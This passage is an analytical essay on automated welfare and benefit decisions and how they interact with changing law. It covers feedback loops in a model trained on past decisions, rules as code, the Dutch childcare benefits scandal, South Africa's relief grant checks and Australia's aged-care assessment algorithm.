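Suppose an agency flags the same number of people for cancellation every year. Under the old law, officials cancelled every payment. Under the new law, they consider each person's circumstances and spare 30%. The agency trains a model on four years of old decisions and one year of new ones, and the model cancels a payment whenever it estimates the chance of cancellation at more than 50%. If nothing in the files distinguishes the people whom officials spared, the model can learn only the average:

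(4 × 100% + 1 × 70%) ÷ 5 = 94%

The model assigns everyone a 94% chance and cancels every payment. The agency might then discard the old decisions and train the model on the new ones alone. The estimate falls to 70%, which is exactly right as an average, but the model still cancels every payment because 70% is above 50%. Someone who checked only the estimate's accuracy would miss the problem.

A model that spared 30% of people at random would spare the right number but mostly the wrong people. Of every 100 people flagged, it would on average cancel the payments of 21 whom officials would have spared, and spare 21 whose payments officials would have cancelled.

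The model needs to know what the officials knew. Suppose the files do show who turned up later the same day, and that those are exactly the people officials spare under the new law. The estimates would then be:

| Training data | People who turned up later | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Four old years and one new year | 80%: cancel | 100%: cancel |
| New year only | 0%: spare | 100%: cancel |

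If the data includes decisions made under the old law, the model still cancels payments to people the new law protects, because officials cancelled such payments in four of the five years. The estimated probability of cancellation would fall below 50% only after more than four years of decisions under the new law. If the model replaced the officials before then, its own cancellations would enter the data as new decisions, and the estimate would never fall below 50%.

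Even the model that gets this example right can only reproduce distinctions that officials have already made, but the 2022 discretion was broad enough to cover circumstances nobody had yet encountered. The Ombudsman's office notes in its guidance that Australian courts have not settled whether an official must exercise every discretion personally, and it recommends that agencies get independent legal advice before they automate one.

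Software is rarely tested across changes in the law, even when people write its rules by hand. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) claims to be the first to compare coded rules with independent records of real outcomes across successive versions of the law. Its system, LexTemporis, applies the law in force on the date of each case. The tests cover three sets of rules, which went through nine, ten and four versions.

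### Rules as code

"Rules as code" is the proposal that governments publish an official machine-readable version of a law alongside the text. According to *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026), the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, promotes it because every organisation that applies a law currently has to interpret the text for itself. If Parliament amended both versions together, an agency would also have new code to install on the day the law changed.

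An experiment by Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested how far programmers' interpretations can diverge, even for a law as simple as a speed limit. They recorded a car's speed during an hour-long commute and gave the data to 52 programmers. Each programmer, working alone, wrote software to count the violations and issue mock tickets. The programs issued anywhere from no tickets to a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit, according to *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog.

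The programmers had to decide whether a continuous stretch of speeding was one offence or many. If a sensor takes a reading every second and a driver stays above the limit for five minutes, one program could issue a single ticket and another could issue 300. A program that tolerates small excesses might issue none. Such tolerance is reasonable in practice, because hills pushed the test car over the limit even when its cruise control was set to the limit.

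Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that the programmers were later asked whether they would drive on roads policed by their own software. All said no except one, who would agree if she could write an exemption for herself.

The programmers had no legal training, and a government office would normally give them a more detailed specification, so real systems probably differ less than those in the experiment. But whoever writes the specification has to make the same choices. The researchers argued that this person should have the authority to make rules, and they recommended common standards and code that outsiders can inspect.

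A later article by Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (2015), argues that legislators write many laws expecting officials to show some leniency. It proposes that an agency that automates one stage of enforcement should preserve human judgement at another. The Australian framework shows that the choice of stage matters. Officials there still judged people's excuses, but Parliament had also given them a choice about the penalty.

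An official coded version would have given all 52 programmers the same answer. It would also force legislators to settle ambiguities that they now leave to others. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* ran every workable reading of Italy's electoral law on the full data from the 2022 general election and found that the choice of reading changed who won some seats. *When logic lays down the law* (2018) found similar ambiguities in the regulation on tachographs, the devices that record lorry drivers' hours, and discussed making the algorithm itself the official law.

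That would mean asking legislators to vote on code that few of them can read. Catala is a programming language meant to let lawyers check code against a statute. In a user study in *Catala* (2021), many French lawyers would not certify that code did exactly what the law required and nothing more. The paper suggests that they did not know the American tax law in the example, and predicts that training would make them more confident. Training may help specialists in this way, but most members of a parliament would have less of it than those lawyers had. If the text prevails over the code instead, someone still has to check that the two agree.

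*Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that few people are fluent in both law and formal logic. Language models could do some of the work of translating legislation into formal rules. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, converted legislation into structured rules, and evaluators rated 60% of the results as equal to or better than manual versions. The other 40% were worse, though newer models may do better. *Implementing Computational Law* recommends having language models translate the law, formal software verify the result and people make the final judgement. Formal verification can find contradictions and gaps in a set of rules, but it would not by itself reveal that a consistent set was based on an outdated Act.

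The code for the Australian amendment would have been short. Under the old rule, the system cancels the payment if the person has failed persistently and has no excuse. Under the new rule, it has to stop at that point and let an official decide what to do. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites Australian commentators who argue that, in general, only prescriptive rules translate readily into code, and a provision that requires judgement needs a human decision-maker.

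Writing that short rule in 2021 could still have helped. Someone at DEWR would have had to specify what the computer should do where the law said "may", and the policy staff and lawyers might have discovered that they disagreed. But DEWR was convinced that nothing would change in practice, so it might instead have published the old rule beside the new text. An easier precaution would be to record which parts of the software depend on each section of the Act, and to review them whenever Parliament amends that section.

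## Dutch childcare benefits: a harsh reading of the law, enforced at scale

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority made parents repay a whole year's childcare benefit over small shortfalls or missing documents. Software helped it choose whom to check. Unlike Robodebt, which had no basis in statute, these demands were based on a law that Parliament had deliberately made harsh. The country's highest administrative court upheld the harshest reading of that law until October 2019.

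### Benefit first, checks later

Under an Act of June 2005, the state paid part of the cost of childcare from registered centres or childminders, depending on the parents' income. It paid in advance, based on the parents' own estimate of the coming year's costs. Parents had to pay the rest themselves and keep bank statements to prove it. At the request of the speaker of the Dutch lower house, the Venice Commission, a body of constitutional lawyers that advises European states, wrote an opinion in 2021. Its *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* reports that nearly everyone who applied received the money, because the authority checked very little at the start. The authority checked afterwards, and could demand repayments going back five years.

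Before Parliament passed the Act, the Council of State, which both advises on bills and acts as the highest administrative court, advised against adopting it without a hardship clause. The Council for the Judiciary feared that such a clause would bring a flood of appeals. Parliament settled on a clause that covered only the effects of the test of a family's assets.

It also moved the work from social services to the tax authority, which had more experience collecting money than paying it out. The authority could not run large-scale checks until 2011. Two years later, it emerged that a gang had recruited people to register as Dutch residents, claim housing and healthcare benefits, and go home with the money. Public and political anger pushed the authority to take a hard line on fraud, which also affected parents claiming childcare benefits. They could complain only to a call centre, and from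 2013 staff apparently had internal instructions not to help the parents concerned.

### All or nothing

Article 26 of the Act provided that a person "shall owe the entire amount of the recovery". This obliged parents to repay whatever the authority reclaimed, but did not set the amount. Under the authority's all-or-nothing approach, parents who could not prove that they had paid their full share had no right to any benefit for that year, even if they had acted in good faith.

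Suppose a family's childcare costs €10,500 a year. It receives €10,000 in benefit and owes €500 itself, but cannot show that it paid the €500. On the strict reading it must repay €10,000. A proportional reading counts €10,000 of the €10,500 as paid and reduces the benefit to match:

€10,000 × (10,000 ÷ 10,500) = €9,524

€10,000 − €9,524 = €476

The strict demand is 21 times as large as the proportional one, and the gap grows as the mistake gets smaller. If the family could prove payment of all but €50 of its share, the proportional demand would fall to about €48, while the strict one would still be €10,000. Over five years, a shortfall of €500 a year would cost the family €50,000 under the strict reading and about €2,380 under the proportional one.

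Many parents went to court, and some won, but the authority appealed and the Council of State upheld the all-or-nothing reading. Dutch judges could test whether a decision was proportionate only if the statute gave the agency some discretion, and Parliament had deliberately written this statute to give none. Dutch parents could therefore win and then lose on appeal, whereas a Robodebt recipient in Australia who won at the tribunal at least escaped that debt.

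On 23 October 2019 the Council of State reversed itself in two rulings. It held in the first that the authority could set the benefit in proportion to what a parent had paid, and in the second that the authority had to weigh the parent's interests before reclaiming money. Drahmann and Jongkind (2020), who annotated the second ruling, reproduce the judges' explanation that years of cases had made clear how serious and extensive the financial consequences were. Article 26 had not changed, so the court's earlier reading of it cannot have been the only possible one.

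The finance ministry turned the first ruling into a formula within two months. The decree *Toeslagen. Verzamelbesluit Toeslagen* (Staatscourant, 2019) gives the example of a parent who receives €9,000 towards a childcare bill of €10,000 but pays the provider only €9,500. The authority reclaims €450, and the parent still owes the provider €500. The decree applied only from the date of the rulings, and parents with older demands had to wait for a compensation scheme.

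### What the model scored

About 583,000 households received the benefit, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, and officials could not examine every file. The tax authority's risk-classification model scored applications for the risk that they contained an error, and officials then assessed the selected applications by hand. The model was trained on past applications that officials had found correct or incorrect. Its indicators and their weights varied between 2013 and 2019.

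Nationality affected the scores through two indicators, which the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022), the junior finance minister, identified in a letter to parliament. One recorded whether the applicant was Dutch. The other recorded the age of the applicant's citizen service number, and a number much newer than its holder suggests that the person came from abroad. The data protection authority concluded in July 2020 that using nationality in the model was discriminatory and that less intrusive methods had been available.

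The risk score also depended on income. According to the Dutch magazine LINDA, the ministry confirmed that at various times from at least March 2016, a low income had raised the score and a higher one had lowered it. Income may have predicted incorrect applications accurately, because a family short of money is more likely to miss a payment to its childminder, and on the strict reading of the law a missed payment made the whole application incorrect. A model that learned to predict such errors would have sent inspectors to the families least able to repay €10,000, whether or not they had cheated.

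The model chose which files an official saw. The official then decided from the papers whether a parent owed money, and the all-or-nothing reading of the law determined how much. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) argues from the history of imperial China that controlling what an official sees is a form of power. Eunuchs at the Tang court began as messengers and came to govern by deciding which reports reached the emperor first. The comparison fits the selection of files better than it fits the size of the debts, which followed from a rule that judges had openly endorsed.

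### Why the inspections seemed to confirm the scores

Inspecting the applications that a model scores highest produces data that can make a poor model look good. In an invented example, two groups of parents each submit 10,000 applications, and one in ten applications from each group contains an error. The model scores Group B higher for no good reason, so officials inspect four times as many applications from Group B.

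| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Applications with an error | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applications inspected | 200 | 800 |
| Errors found | 20 | 80 |
| Errors found per 1,000 applications | 2 | 8 |
| Errors found per 100 inspections | 10 | 10 |

Group B now accounts for 80% of the known errors. The other 1,900 errors never enter the data. If the agency treats uninspected files as correct and retrains the model on the results, Group B will appear four times as risky as Group A, and the new model will direct even more inspections to Group B. Dividing each group's known errors by its number of inspections would show that the groups have equal error rates.

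Training only on inspected files avoids that mistake but allows another. Officials who know that a file has a high score may ask for more documents and so find more gaps. If they find gaps in 20% of Group B's files because they looked twice as hard, the groups' results will differ even if the groups are equally honest and careful. To measure the difference fairly, an agency has to inspect some files at random and hide the scores from the officials who inspect those files.

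### The algorithm or the law?

The scandal can be attributed to the algorithm, which singled out foreigners and the poor, or to the law, which turned a minor lapse into a ruinous debt. We can compare these explanations by considering what would have happened if only the algorithm or only the law had been different.

Suppose officials inspect 1,000 files, and every family that fails the inspection is missing the €500 from the earlier example. They find 100 such families if they pick files at random, and 200 if they use a model that doubles their success rate. Under the strict reading, they demand €1 million without the model and €2 million with it, compared with about €48,000 and €95,000 under the proportional reading. The model therefore doubles the total, while the strict reading multiplies it by 21. A real model might do more or less than double the success rate, but it would have to raise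 it 21-fold to increase the total as much as the strict reading does.

Many families also came under suspicion by another route. In 2013 the authority set up an anti-fraud team known as CAF, which investigated childcare providers and treated all of a provider's customers as suspects. *Aanvullende Analyse CAF zaken* (2020), by Uitvoering Herstel Toeslagen, the agency that handles compensation, describes how investigators first examined the provider and the benefits office then assessed the parents registered with it. In the best-known investigation, CAF 11, the team assumed that 80% of the parents were "bad" and 20% "good". The authority unlawfully stopped the benefits of whole groups of parents, and nobody found any fraud. The two routes overlapped, because the authority sometimes added risk scores to its tips about suspected organisers.

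Officials also labelled 25,000 to 35,000 people as malicious or grossly negligent between 2012 and 2019. The label was unjustified in 94% of cases, because officials had not properly recorded a reason, had no clear evidence or had not told the parents the grounds. Neither the model nor Article 26 required officials to label people this way.

The law and its strict reading therefore mostly explain how large the debts were, and the model partly explains who had to repay them. The Venice Commission similarly suggests that the statute's lack of discretion was arguably the root cause, though it adds that the all-or-nothing approach was the authority's own choice. But the case against the model does not depend on the size of the debts, since picking people for inspection because they are foreign wrongs them even if the inspector finds nothing to reclaim.

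### Who answered for it

Parliament learned in September 2014 how much parents had to repay. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman published a report on the 232 families in the CAF 11 case and recommended compensation, but the authority did not actively offer it. That year its chief legal adviser, Sandra Palmen, wrote an internal memo describing serious problems. Parliament received the full text of the memo in December 2020.

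Before 2019, only a few members of parliament pursued the matter. The Venice Commission heard that parties in narrow Dutch coalitions strongly discourage their members from criticising the government. In the summer of 2019, three persistent members asked about a Rotterdam court ruling, and the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2019) wrote to the lower house about it on the last day the authority could appeal. There was little support within the government for a new reading of the law, and in 2019 officials advised against looking for a way to help the CAF 11 parents under the existing statute, because this would affect the foundations of the whole benefit system.

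In its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented injustice*, a parliamentary inquiry found that the tax authority had breached basic principles of the rule of law and that the legislature and the courts shared the blame. It especially criticised the judges, who for years had helped maintain a "ruthless application" of the rules that went beyond what the law required. A second inquiry, into anti-fraud policy more widely, reached a similar conclusion about all three branches of government in February 2024.

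Prime Minister Mark Rutte apologised on 15 January 2021, and his cabinet accepted political responsibility by resigning the same day. However, an election was already due in March, and Rutte went on to lead the next government. The Council of Europe's *Venice Commission Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens in the Netherlands* (2021) called the failings "serious and systemic" but concluded that the safeguards did eventually work. That assessment is generous, given that the correction came fourteen years after the Act.

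### Compensation in 2026

About 69,000 people applied for redress, and the government recognised more than 43,000 of them as victims. Each victim receives at least €30,000, according to Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026), a government statement from February. By then every recognised parent had received an assessment, but about 7,400 were contesting theirs.

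Compensation has been slower for parents who lost more than the standard payment covers, such as a house or a job. By March, about 19,000 had claimed for extra damage and 3,300 had received compensation for it, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026). One committee had 9,000 parents waiting and would have needed fifteen years to reach them all, so the government asked those parents to switch to a faster procedure.

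Palmen, who wrote the 2017 memo, is now the junior minister responsible for redress. She wants every parent entitled to extra compensation to have an offer by the end of 2027. Most of these parents have chosen the same foundation to handle their claims. It completes about 300 claims a month and would need to complete at least 675 to meet that deadline, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). Nieuws.nl's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* reports that the government is likely to miss the date.

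The government may also have compensated many people who were not victims. The newspaper NRC put the number at 20,000 or more, citing seven people close to the assessments, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). Senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings about this, and real victims waited longer as a result, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). The ministry said it could not confirm the number without reassessing the files, and it will not ask for the money back. A recognised parent gets at least €30,000 and a rejected one gets nothing, so each mistake costs either the government or a victim at least that much.

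The courts are still deciding how far the state's liability extends. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent, as Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) noted in their parliamentary questions, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*. The court treated the family as an exceptional case, according to De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*. Other children will therefore have to prove their own claims.

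### When lawmakers disown the result

Parliament turned against the strict demands once their effects became public. In December 2019 it pressed the government to respond to the Council of State's new rulings, and in the summer of 2020 it enacted a broader hardship clause. It is less clear whether a demand sent in 2015 already conflicted with a democratic decision.

Someone who denies that the rulings conflicted with Parliament's decision can point out that the statute was in force, that its supporters had heard the warning about hardship and preferred efficiency, and that the highest court approved the result. A vote in 2020 does not show what Parliament wanted in 2005, or what members would have chosen in 2013, when fraud was in the news and many of them might have voted for the all-or-nothing rule.

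But Parliament never voted for the all-or-nothing rule. Article 26 did not mention it, and the 2019 rulings held that the existing law allowed a proportional benefit. On that view, the strict demands had always gone beyond the statute, and the conflict can be established without the 2020 vote. This seems the better argument, but Parliament still bears some responsibility, because it had chosen to leave officials without discretion and knew after September 2014 that parents were repaying large sums.

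The case also illustrates Hartzog and colleagues' point about leniency, because it shows how much a statute's effect can depend on officials who are willing to bend it. A local official who knew the family in the example might have let it pay the missing €500 late and closed the file, so the law would have cost the family only that €500. A central office that applies the same text without exception demands €10,000, even though Parliament has not changed the law.

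Leniency also has drawbacks. If officials quietly forgive nine families out of ten, the tenth still owes €10,000, and legislators hear one complaint when they might have heard ten. Officials can also bend rules against people, as the CAF team did when it presumed most parents were cheating. Strict enforcement exposed the defect in the law, but it harmed the parents.

Dutch officials told the Venice Commission about a plan for pilot legislation, which would be a less harmful way to find out what a law does. It would test a law provisionally before Parliament adopts it permanently. A pilot of the 2005 Act might have revealed that the law could lead to a €10,000 demand over a missing €500, but only if it ran for several years, because the authority checked payments only long after making them.

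## South Africa's relief grant: database checks that shut out entitled people

The Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to South African adults with little or no income. Software checks applicants' bank accounts and government records to decide who gets it. South Africa's parliament left the grant's conditions to ministers, unlike the Dutch parliament, which had written the harsh terms of its childcare benefit into the statute. In January 2025, Judge Leonard Twala struck down many of the ministers' rules in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* because they shut out people legally entitled to help. The government appealed, and the checks continue.

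### Who could get the grant

The government introduced the grant in May 2020 as emergency help during the pandemic. It paid R350 a month to unemployed adults who had no income and no other grant. In April 2022 the Minister of Social Development brought it under the Social Assistance Act, which also governs the country's permanent grants. Section 13 of the Act makes a person eligible if they qualify "as prescribed", so the conditions are in regulations made under the Act.

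The regulations of April 2022 replaced the requirement to be unemployed with a requirement to show "insufficient means". The minister also cut the income limit, which had previously applied only in appeals, from R595 to R350 a month. The Black Sash, a civil society organisation, went to court, and the minister agreed in a settlement to raise the limit to R624. This matched the food poverty line at the time, an official estimate of the monthly cost of enough food for one person. The line has since risen to R855 but the limit has stayed at R624 (Sowetan, *Why government is challenging ruling on ‘exclusionary’ SRD grant*, 2026), so someone with R700 a month cannot afford enough food but does not qualify for the grant.

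People could apply for the relief grant only online, although applicants for other means-tested grants can get help at the offices of the South African Social Security Agency, which pays the grants. Civil society groups estimate that about 14% of eligible people have no internet access, according to SABC News' *SRD grant legal battle heads to Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026). The government's lawyers suggested that these people could borrow a smartphone from a friend, a relative or their chief.

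### One refusal, step by step

In a hypothetical example, a woman earns R300 a month washing clothes. In March her brother sends her R250 for her daughter's school shoes, and a neighbour who has no bank account uses hers to receive R200.

The applicant fills in the form on a borrowed phone and declares that she cannot support herself. She answers questions about how she gets basic necessities and how much money she received in the last month, including gifts. The agency then looks for her name in the records of the tax service, the unemployment insurance fund, the student aid scheme and the Department of Home Affairs. Her bank then checks how much money came into her account that month.

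| Paid into her account in March | Counted by the bank check | Income as the court later defined it |
|---|---|---|
| Wages for washing, R300 | R300 | R300 |
| Gift from her brother, R250 | R250 | R0 |
| Neighbour's money, R200 | R200 | R0 |
| Total | R750 | R300 |
| Result under the R624 limit | Refused | Qualifies |

The check counts deposits regardless of their purpose, so a loan she had to repay would have counted too. The organisations that brought the case, the think tank Institute for Economic Justice and the campaign group #PayTheGrants, also complained that the check counted money twice when relatives passed it on. If a mother earns R650 and sends it all to her adult son for food, both accounts show R650 and both lose the grant.

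An old record can also shut out an eligible person. A man whose unemployment insurance ran out the year before may still appear in the fund's database, and the agency did not check why a name was there. In October 2021 the Southern African Labour and Development Research Unit and a team from the National Treasury reported that the unemployment data was more than a year or two old. They estimated that the grant system was wrongly rejecting 4.5 million of 13 million eligible claimants, or about 35%.

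Under the April 2022 regulations, the bank check overrode a database if the two disagreed, which should have protected someone with an empty account. But applicants said under oath that the agency had refused them because of database entries, and the government did not dispute this. It argued instead that applicants should keep their own records up to date. Twala called that argument absurd because the databases belong to the government.

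### Why an appeal could not correct the rule

A refused applicant had 90 days to appeal online to a tribunal whose members the minister appointed. Regulation 6(c) barred any evidence not supplied with the original application, and the form had no place for extra documents. The woman could not send a letter from her brother, and the man could not send proof that his insurance had ended.

The Institute for Economic Justice described the procedure as "repeating the flawed verification process" that had led most people to appeal. Twala described the tribunal's work in less detail, but found that the agency relied on the original information throughout the appeal.

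Repeating a check can correct some mistakes. If a bank had reported on the wrong account, a second request would probably bring the right figures. If the insurance fund had deleted the man's name in the meantime, he would pass the second time. But the woman's figures were accurate, so she would fail again because her deposits total R750, which is over the R624 limit.

New evidence would not be enough for her either, because a tribunal that had to count gifts as income could believe her brother's letter and still refuse her. She needs a tribunal that can decide whether a gift is income. Even if she won, the agency checks accounts every month and could refuse her again in April unless it changed the rule for everyone. In Australia, a tribunal rejected the government's method in Robodebt claimants' cases, but the department kept applying it to everyone else.

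At the hearing in August 2026, the applicants cited a 33% error rate in the databases and a 99% rejection rate on appeal, according to allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026). A high rejection rate proves little by itself, because a system that made no mistakes would also reject every appeal. It is more troubling when combined with the error rate. If the agency wrongly refused 33 of every 100 people who appeal, and only one appeal succeeds, at least 32 people stay wrongly refused. The error rate among people who appeal may differ from the rate among all grant applicants.

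The government conceded in court that the appeal was too narrow and offered to widen it. The existing procedure considered no new facts and apparently had no power to question the rule. The government then relied on the proposed wider appeal to answer several complaints about the checks themselves. Twala objected that the delay would harm people who needed the money.

### From 16 million recipients to 5.6 million

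The legal scholar Mark Gaffley writes in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that the updated digital process reduced the number of recipients from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022. Both numbers come from the court record, but the first is the total number of people who benefited in the early stages, and the second is the number of approvals in April 2022. The monthly figures give a fairer comparison.

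| | March 2022 | April 2022 | March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 15.8 million | 8.1 million | 14 million |
| Approvals | 10.9 million | 5.6 million | 8.3 million |
| Share approved | 69% | 69% | 59% |

Applications and approvals both almost halved in April 2022. The share approved did not change, so the software refusing a larger share of applicants cannot explain the sudden fall in approvals. The minister issued the new regulations on 22 April, and a later version allows payment only on applications made since 1 April 2022. This suggests that existing recipients had to apply again, with about a week of the month left. Some may not have applied in time, and the lower income limit may have discouraged others. Twala recorded as undisputed that stricter criteria had caused the fall, but he did not say how much each criterion contributed.

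The bank and database checks had existed in some form since 2020, so they do not readily explain a drop in a single month. The 2021 estimate of 4.5 million wrongful rejections suggests that the checks were already keeping out many people before the drop.

The income limit probably contributed. By March 2023, seven months after it rose to R624, there were 2.7 million more approvals than in April 2022. But people also had nearly a year to reapply, and nothing in the record separates the two effects.

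The budget cap, a rule that payments must stop when the year's money runs out, did not directly exclude anyone. The government told the court that the money had never run out. The budget may still have had an indirect effect, because the Treasury set it partly by what the agency had spent the year before. When the agency refuses eligible people, it spends less, so the Treasury can justify a smaller budget, which then becomes a reason not to approve more people. The Treasury cut the grant's budget from R44 billion to R36 billion in 2023/24 and to R33.6 billion a year later, which the applicants said would cover about 8 million people. The government estimated that 18.3 million might qualify.

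Kelle Howson, a researcher at the Institute for Economic Justice, argues in Daily Maverick's *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* (2026) that the Treasury set the budget first and that barriers were then added to keep the number of recipients within it.

### What the High Court struck down

The judgment went well beyond the two automated checks.

| Regulation | What it provided | What the court ordered |
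|---|---|---|
| 2(3)(c)(i) | Checks against government databases | Invalid |
| 2(3)(c)(ii) | Checks with banks | Invalid |
| 2(5) | Income limit of R624 | Invalid; government must plan increases |
| 3(2) | Applications online only | Applicants may also use the agency's offices |
| 5(1) | Grant of R370 | Invalid; government must plan increases |
| 5(3)(a) | No payments once the budget runs out | Invalid |
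| 6(c) | No new evidence on appeal | New evidence allowed |

Twala relied mainly on section 27 of the constitution, which gives people who cannot support themselves a right to social assistance. The state must extend this right progressively "within its available resources". He also relied on the right to equality in section 9, because the government treated these applicants worse than applicants for other grants without a good reason. Finally, he relied on the Social Assistance Act, which lets a minister write safeguards against fraud. He held that the Act's purpose was to help people without means, and that a minister may not use safeguards to save money by keeping eligible people out.

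The judge let the word "income" stand in the regulations, but held that it had always meant regular money from work, business or investments, and that "financial support" meant regular money to which a person has a legal right. On that reading, the bank check was wrong even under the ministers' own rules, which never counted a brother's gift as income.

Twala accepted that a grant on this scale needs safeguards and upheld the questionnaire, including its question about gifts. He objected to the "fully automated" bank check because it could not take into account why money had arrived. The agency had called the check a "blunt instrument" in its own reports.

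Twala's finding about motive is easier to dispute, because a check that excludes eligible people may be a careless attempt to stop fraud. He inferred an ulterior purpose partly because the government kept using databases it knew to be unreliable. The applicants also said the Department of Social Development had openly admitted designing the barriers to stay within budget. The department did little to defend itself, and Twala wrote that it and the agency had "totally abdicated their responsibilities" by leaving the case to the Treasury.

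Twala's remedy was also broader than necessary. The applicants had proposed, as an alternative, that the agency ignore the results of the bank check until it had fixed the faults. He struck down the check altogether, which would leave the agency with grant applicants' declarations and the questionnaire.

### Fraud, cost and the budget vote

The Treasury argued that without the bank check the grant would in effect go to everyone who applied, and that no other method proved income as reliably. The Institute for Economic Justice's *IEJ SRD Exclusions Webinar Presentation* (2026) casts some doubt on that reliability. Its survey found that the agency had approved some people whose income was above the limit. About half of them were still below the food poverty line. The sample was not representative, because the researchers had chosen people who had been without the grant for at least a month.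 Some respondents may also have wrongly reported child benefits as income.

The Treasury told the High Court that a narrower definition of "income" would add as much as R60 billion a year to the grant's cost. At R370 a month, that would pay for about 13.5 million more people. If 18.3 million people qualify and 8 million receive the grant, about 10 million are missing out, which is fewer than the Treasury's figure implies. The figure could still be right if the narrower definition made more people eligible, but Twala called the range of cost estimates "highly speculative".

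The government has a better argument based on the budget vote. The Act provides for grants "out of moneys appropriated by Parliament". Parliament had promised help to people who qualified and then funded fewer than half of them. A court that orders more spending arguably takes a decision that belongs to elected politicians, and Judge Twala accepted that he could not set the amount of the grant.

Parliament voted on a sum of money, not on whether gifts were income or old records were true. The government could have lowered the income limit and defended that choice in public. Instead, the checks saved money by rejecting applicants who met the existing limit. The budget argument is therefore much stronger against the orders to raise the R370 grant and the R624 income limit than against the orders on verification.

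Twala himself allowed the government to appeal that March, citing the "complexity and seriousness" of the case (Damons, 2025, *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant*). The Supreme Court of Appeal heard it on 25 August 2026. The Treasury now estimated that the orders would cost between R93 billion and R139 billion a year, depending on how far the grant and the limit rose (Damons, 2026, *South Africa*). Jason Brickhill, for the applicants, answered that these were the highest possible costs and that his clients wanted gradual increases. The R20 increase of 2024 had cost about R2 billion, less than 1% of the social assistance budget.

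Herman van Eeden, representing the department and the agency, argued that the system included about 15 million people and that replacing automation with human decisions would cause "administrative paralysis". He acknowledged that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people but said they could appeal and have their information corrected. The appeal rule that Twala struck down would have prevented them from submitting the correction. The judges pressed the government on the online form, and one asked why staff at the agency's offices could not help people too poor to buy a phone.

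The court had not ruled by 25 November 2026, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). About 8 million people were then receiving the grant, which was still R370. According to Daily Maverick (2026), the agency had contracted six banks to run means tests from March 2025, weeks after the High Court judgment, until July 2027. The government has extended the grant to March 2028, and the Treasury has insisted that a permanent replacement wait for the court's decision.

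## Australian aged care: an algorithm that assessors may not override

Since November 2025, Australia has used software called the Integrated Assessment Tool to work out how much help at home the government will fund for an older person, and how long that person waits for it. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers, but may not change the result, even if it looks clinically wrong. With the job-seeker penalties, Parliament had given officials a choice that the software did not let them make. The aged-care software does have an override function, but the law does not let assessors use it to change someone's level of home support.

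In July 2026 the Senate voted to let assessors override the algorithm. The bill then stalled in the House of Representatives, where the government has a majority.

### From the interview to the funding level

The programme, Support at Home, pays for services such as cleaning, cooking and gardening so that older people can stay out of nursing homes. The assessors work for outside organisations, which won A$1.5 billion in five-year contracts in December 2024, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*. An assessor records what the person can and cannot do, using one or more of 11 standard questionnaires covering areas such as mobility, memory and depression. One algorithm then assigns a funding level and another assigns a priority.

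The eight funding levels run from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to the April 2026 Hindustan Times article *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. A person placed one level too low loses between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year.

A person's priority level determines how long they wait for funding. In mid-2026, people with urgent priority received it within a month, while those with medium priority waited five to six months and those with standard priority seven to eight, according to Aged Care Insite's *Aged care wait times fall as human override debate intensifies* (2026). HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* reports that more than 6,400 people had died while waiting, though that figure does not show how many would have survived with earlier help.

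Internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom-of-information law describe three layers in the funding algorithm. The first measures how well a person functions, and the second measures how far they already get the help they need. The third covers "compounding factors", which make a person's care more complicated than that of others with similar scores. This third layer uses regression equations, which give each factor a weight estimated from data and add up the results.

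The following scheme is invented and much simpler than the real one, but it has the same three layers. Anyone with 30 to 35 points gets level 4, and anyone with 36 to 41 gets level 5.

| Layer | What the assessor records | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Functional ability | Needs help to wash, dress and cook | 32 |
| Needs already met | Daughter cooks at weekends | −5 |
| Compounding factors | Lives alone | +3 |
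| Compounding factors | Moderate risk of falls | +4 |
| Total | | 34 (level 4) |

Suppose this woman has motor neurone disease, and the assessor expects her to need a wheelchair within months. If no question covers how fast an illness is progressing, her total stays at 34. An assessor who could override the algorithm could choose level 5 and explain why. Without that power, the assessor can only change an answer. Recording her risk of falls as severe, worth 6 points instead of 4, would raise her total to 36 and put her in level 5.

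The department insists that the tool is a rules-based algorithm, not artificial intelligence, according to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*. That description fits the first two layers better than the third, which resembles a simple learned model because its weights come from data. But the weights stay the same until the department updates them, and an outsider with the equations could check them by hand.

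### How assessors lost the override

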